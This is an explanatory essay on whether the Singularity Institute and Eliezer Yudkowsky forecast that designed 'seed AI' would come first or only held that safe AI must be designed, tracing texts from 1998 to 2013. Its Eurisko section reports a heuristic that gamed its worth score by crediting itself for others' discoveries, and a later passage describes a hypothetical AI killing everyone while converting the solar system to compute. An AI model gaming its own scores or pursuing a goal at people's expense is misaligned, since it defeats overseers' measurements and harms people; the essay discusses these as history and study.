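# Did the Singularity Institute predict that designed AI would come first, or only that safe AI must be designed?

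## The Singularity Institute, seed AI and Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that set out in 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than people and to make sure that it treated people well. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing since the late 1990s about a "seed AI", a program designed by people that would understand and rewrite its own code until it passed human ability. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are instead neural networks, whose numerical parameters are adjusted by an automatic procedure using enormous quantities of data. Nobody wrote their inner workings by hand. People often count this as a failed prediction, but whether it is one depends on what Yudkowsky and the institute claimed: that designed AI would come first, that only a designed AI could be safe, that design was a workable route to AI, or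 only that they meant to take that route themselves.

### The institute and its main author

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI writes in its own history that the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem.

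The institute originally planned to build the AI itself. The Timelines site's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose the institute gave on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, described its long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. This was a purpose rather than a forecast, but anyone who sets out to build the first such AI by design must think design has some chance of getting there first. The practical work did not go far. In July 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language intended to help build the AI, and in 2003 it cancelled the project.

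Over the next decade, the institute's stated purpose moved away from building AI. By 2013, according to Timelines, its mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and it would build such an intelligence only "as necessary". The institute's new name dates from 30 January of that year. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and that the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. MIRI (2013) also described the mission as unchanged, which is fair if the mission is for AI to benefit society, but less so if it includes the founders' plan in 2000 to build AI themselves.

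For years Yudkowsky was the institute's main technical author, so statements attributed to the institute are often his. His book-length *Creating Friendly AI* is an official institute publication, but in it he states his own intentions in the first person ("I don't plan on using evolution to build a seed AI"). Exceptions include the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who became director of research in 2007 and led the institute's work on OpenCog, an open-source AI project, and Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011 and wrote his own book about the coming of advanced AI. Their expectations are weak evidence of what Yudkowsky expected.

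### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky claimed the term "seed AI" as his own invention. In a mailing-list message of November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. A few weeks later Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, added that it would start out "dumber than human". The fullest account of what happens next is the one that Yudkowsky (2002) gave in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. In outline:

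1. Programmers build a complete but feeble mind. Its parts are primitive, but they already work together as a whole.
2. The AI begins to improve small pieces of itself, where the programmers can supply a clear measure of success. At this stage people still do nearly all the work.
3. Each improvement to the AI is also an improvement to the thing doing the improving. A slightly better AI may be able to go back to a component it has already changed and change it again, for the better.
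4. As more of the system becomes the AI's own work, its share of the progress grows. In the 1999 version the process ends when the AI reaches the limits of its hardware, or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology and so build whatever it needs.

This loop is recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky distinguished it from two processes that look similar. Human culture grows faster and faster because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but human brains have stayed much the same. Biological evolution also built intelligence at an accelerating pace, but the process of mutation and selection did not itself improve. He called both "weakly self-improving" because a fixed improver works on a growing stock of material. In a seed AI, the improver itself gets better, and he saw no precedent for that in nature.

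He also warned that one round of self-improvement need not make another possible, and that if the AI has rewritten only a few small components, the gains from a further round will be small. He described four stages in the balance between programmers and machine. In the first, the AI is no more use than an optimising compiler, which makes code run faster without understanding what the code is for. In the second, it can improve a handful of its own components. In the third, it does a significant portion of the work, while human creativity drives overall progress. In the fourth, humans and the AI make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are still better at it. He thought a seed AI would make self-improvement possible, but that self-improvement was not a shortcut to building one. Human designers had to create general intelligence first, a step that the builders of today's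 systems have left to training.

So not every AI that improves AI is a seed AI. According to an early revision of the entry on the term at LessWrong, the community site Yudkowsky started in 2009, any sufficiently intelligent being could work out how to improve itself, but the makers of a seed AI build it for self-modification from the start. A neural network that becomes good at programming and then helps to produce its successor carries out part of the self-improvement loop, but it wasn't designed to do so.

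### Eurisko, the early example

The one working program that the early texts could cite was Eurisko, written by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat around the start of the 1980s. It consisted almost entirely of heuristics, or rules of thumb, each written as code in the programming language Lisp. Some heuristics dealt with a subject, such as a game or the layout of a computer chip. Others operated on heuristics, including themselves. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives an example in which one rule produced "investigate cases close to extremes" from the rule "investigate extreme cases". Eurisko did this crudely, by splicing, altering and combining fragments of Lisp. Many of the results crashed when they ran, and the program discarded them and continued.

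Eurisko also produced a famous failure. It scored each heuristic's worth and raised the scores of those that contributed to valuable discoveries. Lenat reported that one new heuristic rose almost to the top of the scale by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic led to a valuable discovery. No one had programmed it to do this. A program that can change its own rules can find ways to raise a score without contributing to discoveries, and a more capable program could presumably find subtler ones.

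Yudkowsky became a little less enthusiastic about Eurisko as he learned more. In *The Plan to Singularity* he called it the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI. By June 2001 he had obtained Lenat's original papers, and he wrote that Eurisko was "in a sense" the first attempt at a seed AI, but that it lacked general intelligence and was far from able to rewrite all of itself. In the 2002 paper he acknowledged that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but complained that later researchers had hardly reused the ideas.

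Even Eurisko, the model case of a seed AI, did not get all of its abilities from deliberate design. Yudkowsky described it as "mutating" its heuristics. It made variants, tested them and kept the ones that worked. This is close to directed evolution, except that the heuristics were readable rules and a person had written the system they ran in.

### Friendly AI

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose actions reliably benefit people and do not harm them. He applied it to systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world, and to everything such systems might later become. Covering those later versions is the difficult part, because the good behaviour of an AI that rewrites itself many times has to survive every rewrite, including changes to the parts that produce the behaviour. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI staying unintelligent or believing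 something false, since the AI would eventually outgrow it.

In one scenario Yudkowsky discussed, an AI is given the task of settling a famous mathematical conjecture and converts the whole solar system into computing hardware to do it, killing everyone in the process. It does this without ill will, because its goal leaves out nearly everything people care about. As a remedy, Yudkowsky wanted an architecture that would let the AI learn what people mean by good behaviour, correct its makers' errors, and keep the goal of doing both after it had changed itself. He did not think a long list of prohibitions would solve the problem, because programmers would certainly make mistakes in it. His scheme relies heavily on learning, but people design the structure that governs the learning.

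Yudkowsky's glossary gives "Friendly AI" three meanings: the field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is currently Friendly. If "Friendly" means "designed to be Friendly", the claim that only a designed AI can be Friendly is nearly true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he chose the term to avoid implying any particular internal mechanism, and that it covers any behaviour a person would call friendly. If the term is used this way, the claim could turn out to be false. The discussion below uses "Friendly" in this broader sense.

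### Writing, evolving and training a program

Tic-tac-toe is enough to show how the three ways of getting a capable program differ.

A programmer can write the player. There are nine possible opening moves and eight replies to each, or 72 sequences after two moves, and a computer can follow every line of play to its end. The programmer tells it to do that and to choose a move from which the opponent cannot force a win. The programmer can then explain any move the program makes and prove, without watching a game, that it will never lose.

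The programmer can instead evolve a table. He starts with a thousand tables, each of which assigns a random move to every position on the board. He plays them against one another, keeps the best hundred, copies those with a few random changes, and repeats this for many generations until he has a table that wins. He knows how he tested it and can look up its move in any position, but the only reason for an entry is that tables containing it tended to survive. If the other tables never played a certain opening, the winning table's answer to it may be nonsense.

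To train a player, the programmer sets up a small neural network. Nine numbers describing the board go in, thirty intermediate units combine them, and nine scores come out, one for each square. Such a network has 579 adjustable numbers, most of them the "weights" on its connections, and at the outset they are random. The programmer shows it a position along with the correct move and measures the error E, the gap between the scores it gave and the scores it should have given. Calculus then shows, for each weight w, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and by how much. Every weight moves a small step in the helpful direction:

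w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent. After many thousands of steps, the network plays well. The programmer knows the network's layout, the examples and the adjustment rule, and can print out all 579 numbers, but none of them is a reason for any particular move. With patience, someone might still work out how such a small network plays. The leading systems of 2026 have many billions of weights, and their builders can explain only fragments of what happens inside them.

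A designed AI is one whose architecture and goal system people wrote deliberately and can explain, even if some of its parts learn. A trained AI gets its abilities mostly from the automatic adjustment of weights on data. People choose its layout, its data and its measure of error, but they do not specify how it arrives at an answer. A system is opaque when its builders cannot say how it reaches its decisions, which can be true of both trained AIs and evolved programs.

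The early texts cover evolution in much more detail than training. In 2002 Yudkowsky grouped neural networks with evolutionary computation as general-purpose tools that can learn a problem if the path to a solution is gradual enough for the computing power available. That grouping is sound for some purposes, because neither method gives the builder an explanation of how the result works. But evolution makes random changes and keeps what survives, while gradient descent calculates which direction to change the network in. The objection that evolution is blind is therefore much weaker against a trained network, though the objection that the result is opaque still applies in full.

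### The texts and their dates

These are the main writings at issue, with dates mostly from Timelines.

- *Coding a Transhuman AI*: first version 1998. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, announced the rewritten version on 18 May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."
- *The Plan to Singularity*: 1 January 2000. Yudkowsky marked large parts of it obsolete that September, after the institute had come into being.
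- *General Intelligence and Seed AI*: 2001.
- *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*: 15 June 2001, a day after the institute's shorter *Guidelines on Friendly AI*.
- *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*: draft April 2002; in print, as Yudkowsky (2007), in a volume that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin.
- *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*: 2004, on what a Friendly AI should aim for.
- Yudkowsky's chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*: written in 2005, published in 2008.
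- The blog posts known as the Sequences: complete by April 2009.
- The debate with the economist Robin Hanson: November and December 2008. The institute, by then MIRI, republished it as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.
- Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*: February 2013.

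## How to tell a forecast from a requirement, a method claim or a plan

A writer who argues for designing AI may be stating a forecast, a requirement, a method claim or a plan. Different evidence would refute each, so the existence of powerful trained AI can refute one without refuting the others.

- The forecast is that the first general AI will be a designed AI. It is false if the first general AI is trained, evolved or copied from a human brain.
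- The requirement is that only a designed AI can be made Friendly, whichever kind comes first. It is false if anyone makes a trained or evolved AI that is Friendly and stays so after rewriting itself.
- The method claim is that design is a workable route to general AI, or a more efficient one than evolution, training or brute computing force. "Workable" is false if no realistic effort could get there by design. "More efficient" is false if another route takes less effort.
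- The plan is the institute's stated intention to build a seed AI itself. As a statement of intention, it is false only if the institute never meant to do it. The institute could fail, or give up, without having said anything untrue.

The forecast is the easiest of these to check, though someone has to decide whether a system is general enough to count. Most AI systems wrap a trained network in hand-written code, but that doesn't make them designed AIs.

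The requirement, that only designed AI can be safe, is harder to refute. A trained AI that comes first doesn't refute it, and a trained AI that does great harm is what a believer in it would expect. A harmful designed AI doesn't refute it either, because "only" makes design necessary, not sufficient. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, as "quite unconvinced" that provably safe general AI is feasible. Someone who went further and thought that nobody could make any AI safe would have to accept the requirement, since there could be no safe AI that wasn't designed, but it would give them no reason to prefer design.

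It also matters whether the author means that only a designed AI can *be* Friendly or that people can *know* that an AI is Friendly only if it was designed. A trained AI that behaved well for a century by luck would refute the first claim but not the second. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro similarly distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good grounds for confidence that it is.

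### How the claims bear on one another

Suppose an engineer says that only a designed bridge, one whose loads someone has calculated, is safe. She may well be right, but villagers in a hurry may still lay a tree trunk across the river. To turn her requirement into a forecast, she would have to add that the villagers know about the danger, care about it and will wait for her calculations. With AI, the same would have to be true of every capable builder in the world, because one careless builder who finishes first is enough to make the forecast false.

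If she adds instead that the villagers may lay the trunk before she has finished, she is giving a warning. Likewise, if safe AI must be designed and an opaque AI may come first, then an unsafe AI may come first. This warning is in tension with the forecast that designed AI will come first, because someone who gives an opaque AI a 0.6 probability of coming first can give a designed one at most 0.4. But "may" doesn't have to mean "probably". Someone who gives the opaque AI a probability of 0.1 can sincerely warn about it and still expect designed AI to come first, so a warning by itself rules out only near-certainty that designed AI will come first.

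Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh applied a similar distinction in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) to Omohundro's earlier paper on the drives that advanced AIs would develop. They thought Omohundro had made a strong case that AIs *could* develop dangerous drives, but that he needed further assumptions to show that they very likely *would*.

In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro state a requirement but do not forecast that designed AI would come first, so the paper can't be counted as a failed prediction. They argue that mathematical proof is the only path to a guarantee of safe, controlled AI. They also describe companies racing to build general AI, and they think it likely that machines will take control if safety research stays as small as it was then. In their own scheme, trained neural networks would do the early work of discovering useful algorithms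 and helping to turn them into ordinary code that comes with a proof of its good behaviour.

The method claim implies the forecast only if builders take the most efficient route. Often they don't know which route that is, or they lack something it requires. Design requires a theory of intelligence, so builders without one can't use it, even if it would be the most efficient route for someone who had the theory.

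Hardware can also decide which method wins. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that lost for a long time. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the slopes that gradient descent needs, in 1963 and reinvented it twice, but deep networks were not widely accepted until decades later. In the meantime, AI researchers favoured Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that suited hand-written rules, and ordinary processors were bad at the huge matrix multiplications that deep networks need. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at them. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores for a network that classified cats, and a year later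 another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

So the long dominance of hand-written AI was partly due to the tools of the time, and the present dominance of trained AI may be too. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about generative AI, where chips optimised for one type of network could lock in an approach that is merely expedient. This doesn't show that design is more efficient, since, as Hooker admits, it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But design could be the better method and still come second, so a win for training is some evidence against the method claim, not a refutation of it.

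One version of the method claim implies a forecast without any premise about builders. If design is the *only* route that works, the first general AI, if there ever is one, must be designed. So it matters a lot whether an author says that training and evolution cannot succeed, or only that they are slow, wasteful or dangerous.

### Four questions to ask of a sentence

Most sentences about designed AI don't come labelled, but four questions will usually sort them.

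1. What is the sentence about? A forecast is about the world, a plan is about the author's own project, and a requirement is about a standard that an AI has to meet. A method claim compares ways of working.
2. Does it carry a probability, a date, or words such as "by default" or "most likely"? In a sentence about the world, these are signs of a forecast. In a sentence about the author's own project, a date is usually a target.
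3. What does the author write about rival routes? If he thinks they might get there first, he is not making a confident forecast. If he thinks they cannot work, he is committed to one.
4. Does he give safety as a reason for design? If so, he is probably stating a requirement. If his reason is speed or cost, it is more likely a method claim.

An invented example of a forecast is "The first machine to match a human mind will most likely be one whose makers understand it." The sentence is about the world, gives no safety reason, and uses "most likely" to express a probability above one half.

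The sentence "A mind that nobody understands cannot be trusted once it can rewrite itself, and somebody may build one before we are ready" is a warning. The first half is a requirement, because it sets a standard and gives a safety reason for it. The second half allows that a mind nobody understands might come first, so reading the sentence as a forecast that designed AI will come first would reverse its meaning.

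"We will have a working seed AI by 2010" is a plan with a target, despite the "will" and the date, because it is about the author's own project. It would also be a forecast if he added that nobody else would be close by then.

The sentence "True AI will come from a theory of intelligence, not from bigger computers" is ambiguous. It might be a forecast, or it might be advice to researchers about what works, just as "good bread comes from slow dough" is advice to bakers. The question about rival routes is the most useful test here. If the author goes on to discuss what would happen should someone succeed with bigger computers, he can't have meant that this was impossible, and the sentence is a method claim. If he explains that no amount of computing could ever produce true AI, he is committed to the forecast. If the passage doesn't settle the matter, it is best to keep both readings and score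 each separately.

Sympathy is a poor guide in such cases, because critics of the institute have a motive to read requirements as forecasts and defenders have a motive to do the reverse. Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable version of a claim that evidence could refute, and they warn against the old debating trick of stretching an opponent's claims while narrowing one's own.

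Some published schemes for sorting statements about the future don't make these distinctions. *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (2026) sorts sentences from company reports and puts expectations, plans, commitments, targets and forecasts about a particular company into a single class. That class is useful for finding sentences about the future, but not for telling which of them can turn out wrong. Automating the reading is also not easy when the claims are implicit. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an early reasoning model extract predictions from a newspaper article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, and it matched ten of the fourteen that human readers had found. Those predictions were fairly explicit, and Spicer left open whether the method would work on texts that only imply them.

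### What a plan commits its author to

A plan isn't a forecast, but it can still imply something about one. Let *a* be the probability that the author gives to his own designed project producing the first general AI. Whenever that happens, designed AI has come first. Designed AI can also come first because somebody else's designed project wins. So if he is consistent,

P(designed AI comes first) ≥ a

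To get the full figure, let *r* be the chance that the first general AI is a designed one, given that his own project doesn't produce it. Then

P(designed AI comes first) = a + (1 − a) × r

With *a* = 0.3, he must give at least 0.3 to designed AI coming first and at most 0.7 to everything else, including the possibility that nobody ever builds a general AI. If he thinks there is a one in ten chance that another designed project comes first when his own doesn't, the total is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. Even an author this remarkably confident about his own project can therefore expect, without contradicting himself, that designed AI won't come first.

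With *a* = 0.02, the plan commits him only to a probability of at least 0.02, which is very low, but the plan may still be sensible. Suppose success would be worth 1,000 units more to him than not trying, and he gives up 5 units to make the attempt. The expected gain is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units, four times what he gives up. He would break even at *a* = 5/1,000 = 0.005. An outsider who knows both values and sees him go ahead, but has no other evidence, can infer only that he put his chances at 0.005 or more.

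A plan is even weaker evidence of a forecast when its author also holds the requirement, and the more firmly he holds it, the weaker the evidence is. If he thinks that an opaque AI would be a catastrophe and that only a designed AI could be Friendly, he has so much to gain from getting the designed one built first that he has reason to try even if he is very unlikely to succeed.

Someone can say "we will build the first general AI" to announce an attempt, in good faith, while doubting that it will work. This holds whether or not intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, which philosophers dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), many hold that the belief is part of the intention, which would explain why "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds peculiar. Donald Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on his paper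 to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether he is succeeding. Defenders of the link can reply that he intends only to *try*.

In another sense, a plan does commit its author to something substantial. Armstrong and colleagues treat a plan as a conditional prediction that it will achieve its goal if someone carries it out. Their case study is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI research its name. The organisers thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in a single summer. Armstrong and colleagues judged these predictions very wrong in hindsight but plausible for their time. In this sense, a plan to build a seed AI comes close to the claim that design is workable. But a conditional prediction is tested only if someone carries out the plan, and the institute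 cancelled its programming language before it had written an AI in it.

### Target dates, silences and later restatements

The most common mistake in reading plans is to treat a target date as an expected date. In *Software Estimation: Demystifying the Black Art*, the software engineer Steve McConnell distinguishes an estimate, which predicts how long a project will take, from a target, which describes what the business would like, and a commitment, which is a promise. For example, a company may need a product ready for a trade show in May whether or not anyone thinks it can be finished by then.

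OpenAI's goals were also taken for a prediction in autumn 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company "may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. In The Information's *How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?*, the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo called the same dates a "very specific prediction". OpenAI reached the first goal on time, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), but that doesn't show how likely the company had thought this was beforehand.

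A date in a scenario can mislead in a similar way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. By then its lead author's median date for an explosion in AI capability, the date by which he gave it even odds, had moved to 2028. The group kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains. Newspapers later implied that the group had been confident of 2027, which it denied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Similarly, an author can think a route the most likely one and still think it probably won't come first. If an author gives design a probability of 0.4, training 0.3 and brain-copying 0.3, design is the most likely route, but there is a 0.6 chance that another comes first.

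Not mentioning neural networks is different from denying that they could lead to general AI. Someone convinced that they never could would quite often say so, while someone who had never given them much thought would usually not mention them. Suppose that four in ten of the convinced leave them out, against nine in ten of the indifferent. Then the omission cuts the odds that the author was convinced by more than half. It would be different if he had gone through every route to general AI he could think of, one by one, and left neural networks off the list. Even then, the omission might show only that he didn't foresee their success, which is a real failure of foresight but not a false statement about them.

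Authors and their critics also read later restatements into earlier texts. Armstrong and colleagues insist on judging a prediction by its original wording, because people misremember their past views in their own favour. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the 1960s and later maintained that he had never called its goals impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard that later claim because his 1965 paper strongly suggested that progress had a limit. They also compared assessments of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him scores such as 102 out of 108. When nine volunteers independently assessed his predictions for 2009, 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true".

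Kaj Sotala, one of the paper's three authors, worked on it while he was a researcher at the institute, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2014), so it is fair to apply the paper's standard to the institute's own texts. If Yudkowsky explained in 2008 what he had meant in 2000, the explanation is good evidence of his views in 2008 and much weaker evidence of what he had claimed in 2000. A critic's paraphrase from the 2020s has the same weakness, because the critic already knew that neural networks had become the dominant approach.

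## Texts of 1998 to 2000: design as the way to make AI work

In his earliest writing about AI, Yudkowsky argued for designing AI because he thought that was the way to make it work. He also discussed safety, but as something to build into a designed AI, not as the reason for designing it. Most of what he wrote in these years is therefore a plan or a claim about method. But in a few messages of September 1998, he stated the claim about method so strongly that it amounts to a forecast that designed AI would come first.

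### The design in *Coding a Transhuman AI*

On 7 September 1998 Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. The document was about half finished and already 210 kilobytes long. Yudkowsky (1998) explained in *Singularity Analysis* that it had grown out of a reply to the philosopher Max More, who was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead straight to something far more intelligent.

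The AI was to be built around "domain modules", each dealing with one subject, such as source code or cash flow. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky summarised the four things a module had to let the AI do:

1. Represent the subject, in data structures that mirror its parts.
2. Notice simple facts about it. Small programs label the data with similarities, causes and sequences in time.
3. Understand it, by connecting those facts to goals, so that the AI can work out what a part is for.
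4. Invent, by starting with a goal and creating a design that achieves it.

A programmer who wanted help with cash flow would write down how cash flow behaves, and the rest of the system would handle planning and prediction. The module for source code mattered most, because it would let the AI work on itself. Yudkowsky compared human programmers, who have no such module in their brains, to blind painters.

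This design used neural networks and evolution only as parts. Three days after the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that he had added a section on them under the name "pattern-catchers". Evolving processes would supply the AI's intuitions or help it form symbols. They had to be small so that a computer could run a large breeding population of them, and he did not propose to evolve the AI as a whole. In another message that day, he wrote that his AI was "based on neither neural nets, nor rule-based systems". He said that flatworm brains were based on neural networks but human brains used more powerful principles, so for him the human brain's ability to think was not an argument for neural networks.

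Yudkowsky explained his preference most clearly to Joe Jenkins, a list member. Yudkowsky had said that designing a new mind was easier than untangling an evolved one, and Jenkins asked whether "design" might mean breeding a mind with genetic algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that it meant someone sitting down, thinking until he understood what the brain does and how, and then deliberately programming it. He said that a bred mind would be no easier to untangle, and that this was why *Coding a Transhuman AI* recommended neural networks only as "a last resort". Jenkins also asked why anyone needed to untangle a whole natural mind. Yudkowsky answered that otherwise nobody could make basic improvements to it, only add "surface links to pocket calculators".

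He already objected to opaque minds in 1998, but his reason was that they are hard to improve. A seed AI has to understand its own workings to rewrite them, so an opaque one would be a bad place to start even if it were harmless.

### Whether anything else could work

On 14 September Yudkowsky went further. Emmanuel Charpentier, another member of the list, had suggested that memory, analogy and imagination might well emerge from better artificial neural networks, because existing ones were so simple and yet so effective at some tasks. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) described two schools of thought and called both "flat wrong". Classical AI treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by high-level rules. Connectionism, as he defined it, holds that nobody can program intelligence explicitly and that it has to be "caught in a neural net". He wrote that thought "has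 to be programmed BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK" and does not appear by magic inside a neural network. His example of this approach was Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that finds analogies by building them up from smaller elements such as bonds and groups.

Yudkowsky's claim in this message is about method, but it commits him to a forecast that designed AI would come first, whether or not he had one in mind. He thinks thought has to be programmed by hand and that other routes to AI don't work. If so, nobody will get a thinking machine by training one, and the first general AI will be a designed one. The message gives no date or probability and doesn't mention safety.

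This one message is limited evidence. Yudkowsky wrote it as a quick reply in an argument he said he had no wish to fight again, and the networks he was dismissing were tiny. Only six days earlier, he had listed neural networks among the handful of real successes in the history of AI. Still, he did write "has to", and he had considered neural networks and rejected them as a way of producing thought.

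### The exchange with Robin Hanson

The list of successes comes from Yudkowsky's argument with the economist Robin Hanson, which they resumed in their 2008 debate. Hanson thought that intelligence grows through many small improvements spread across a whole economy. He saw no reason why a single seed AI working alone should find a long run of large, easy ones. Yudkowsky thought that the history of AI consisted of rare breakthroughs in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". The breakthroughs he named were Eurisko, Copycat, neural networks, the speech-recognition system Hearsay II and David Marr's work on vision.

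Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights were all that mattered, Yudkowsky should be able to write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as anyone else. On 10 September Yudkowsky wrote them down, in about a line each. The insight behind neural networks was to "catch a pattern in a lot of small, trainable elements" instead of programming it. He added that people can state general relativity in two sentences and still need years to understand it. Hanson had also pointed out that Lenat, Eurisko's own author, now believed that progress depended on collecting huge numbers of small facts, as he was doing in a project called Cyc. Yudkowsky said that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed in all its major goals.

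Most of this argument is about what happens after somebody has built a seed AI. Yudkowsky expressed the difference between a seed AI and other growing systems in an equation:

y′ = P(y)

Here y is the AI's level of ability, and its rate of increase, y′, depends on y itself instead of on evolution or technology. He didn't think a real AI would follow the equation, and offered to bet all his worldly possessions that it wouldn't. He meant the equation only to show that Hanson's comparisons with human history were unreliable. None of this is a prediction about what kind of AI will come first.

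One sentence in the message is a forecast by the usual tests. Hanson had said that AIs would be subject to evolutionary selection, as people have been. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't think it plausible that "the raw power to run a thousand evolving seed AIs" would arrive before the power to build a single self-enhancing one. His sentence is about the world, "plausible" expresses a probability, and "before" puts the two routes in order of arrival.

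It is a forecast about hardware. A breeding population of a thousand AIs needs a thousand times as much computing power as one seed AI. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so computers that could run one seed AI would have to double in power ten times to run the population. At two years per doubling, design would have a head start of about twenty years.

Two assumptions make the head start look safer than it was. The first is that designers will know what to write once they have a powerful enough computer. If they are still working on the theory twenty years later, the breeders will have caught up. Yudkowsky expected delays, and told Hanson that even with a seed AI to work on, there would be "a long period while we add more computers" and adjust the code.

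The second assumption is that an evolved mind needs as much computing power to run as a hand-written one. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky said he didn't know how efficient human programmers would be compared with the process that wires the brain. He thought a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the power of a human brain, or might reach human ability on a tenth of that power. If the pessimistic figure is right and evolved minds are as efficient as brains, a thousand evolved minds need only ten times as much power as one hand-written AI, and the head start shrinks from twenty years to about seven.

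The sentence also doesn't cover trained AI. Gradient descent adjusts one network repeatedly, without running a thousand rival minds side by side. Training takes a lot of computing power too, but Yudkowsky didn't estimate how much. His sentence is therefore good evidence that he expected design to beat evolution, but it is no evidence of whether he expected design to beat training.

His message of 14 September covers training. In his reply to Jenkins on 10 September, he said that copying a human brain into a computer, usually called uploading, would need nanotechnology so advanced that someone would long since have destroyed the Earth with it. Within five days, he had placed design ahead of evolution, uploading and neural networks. He never combined these three comparisons into a prediction that the first general AI would be designed, but together they imply it, provided anybody builds a general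 AI at all.

### Replies to the second version

The second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* came out in May 2000. Yudkowsky described it in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* as a discussion of how to build a general intelligence and of the special problems of one that rewrites itself. This is the "workable" form of the method claim. In replies on the Extropians list, other people defended the rival routes.

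Matt Gingell's objection to Yudkowsky has held up rather well, because it comes close to describing trained AI. He thought the starting program should be "a burbling infant". Instead of writing a data structure for objects, the builder should connect a powerful learning system to raw pixels and let it develop its own representations. The system should discover cause and effect by itself, and even which control line moves which limb.

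Eugene Leitl, also replying to Yudkowsky, argued for using evolution. He said it was the only method known for certain to have produced intelligence, and that it usually produced better programs than people did, though "in opaque fashion". He cited evolved electronic circuits that used far fewer parts than a human designer would have, but conceded that the method didn't yet work for very complex tasks. Because most random changes to a program make it crash, he suggested first evolving a better way of making changes. In September 2000, Leitl wrote that there was every reason to presume that a superintelligence "won't come from explicit programming by humans".

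Leitl's sentence is a plain forecast. Yudkowsky's position has to be inferred from what he said about each rival, so it is harder to tell how sure of it he was.

### *The Plan to Singularity* and its dates

*The Plan to Singularity* is the easiest of these texts to misread because it has the most dates. In it, Yudkowsky described how to get from the world of 2000 to the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than human. He called the plan "an interventionist timeline" and said that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it. He wrote that the project's target date should be 2010, and preferably 2005, but that this was "not the most likely date", only the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies.

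Yudkowsky was stating a plan, and he set its target by estimating how long the work would take. He allowed about four years to create a programming language and a simple AI that businesses would use, and six more for everything else. He called all his development times wild guesses, and admitted that four years for the first stage made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". In June 1999, when a list member asked whether he had started building the AI, he answered that he was still trying to arrange for the hardware, the volunteers and the will in the computing community.

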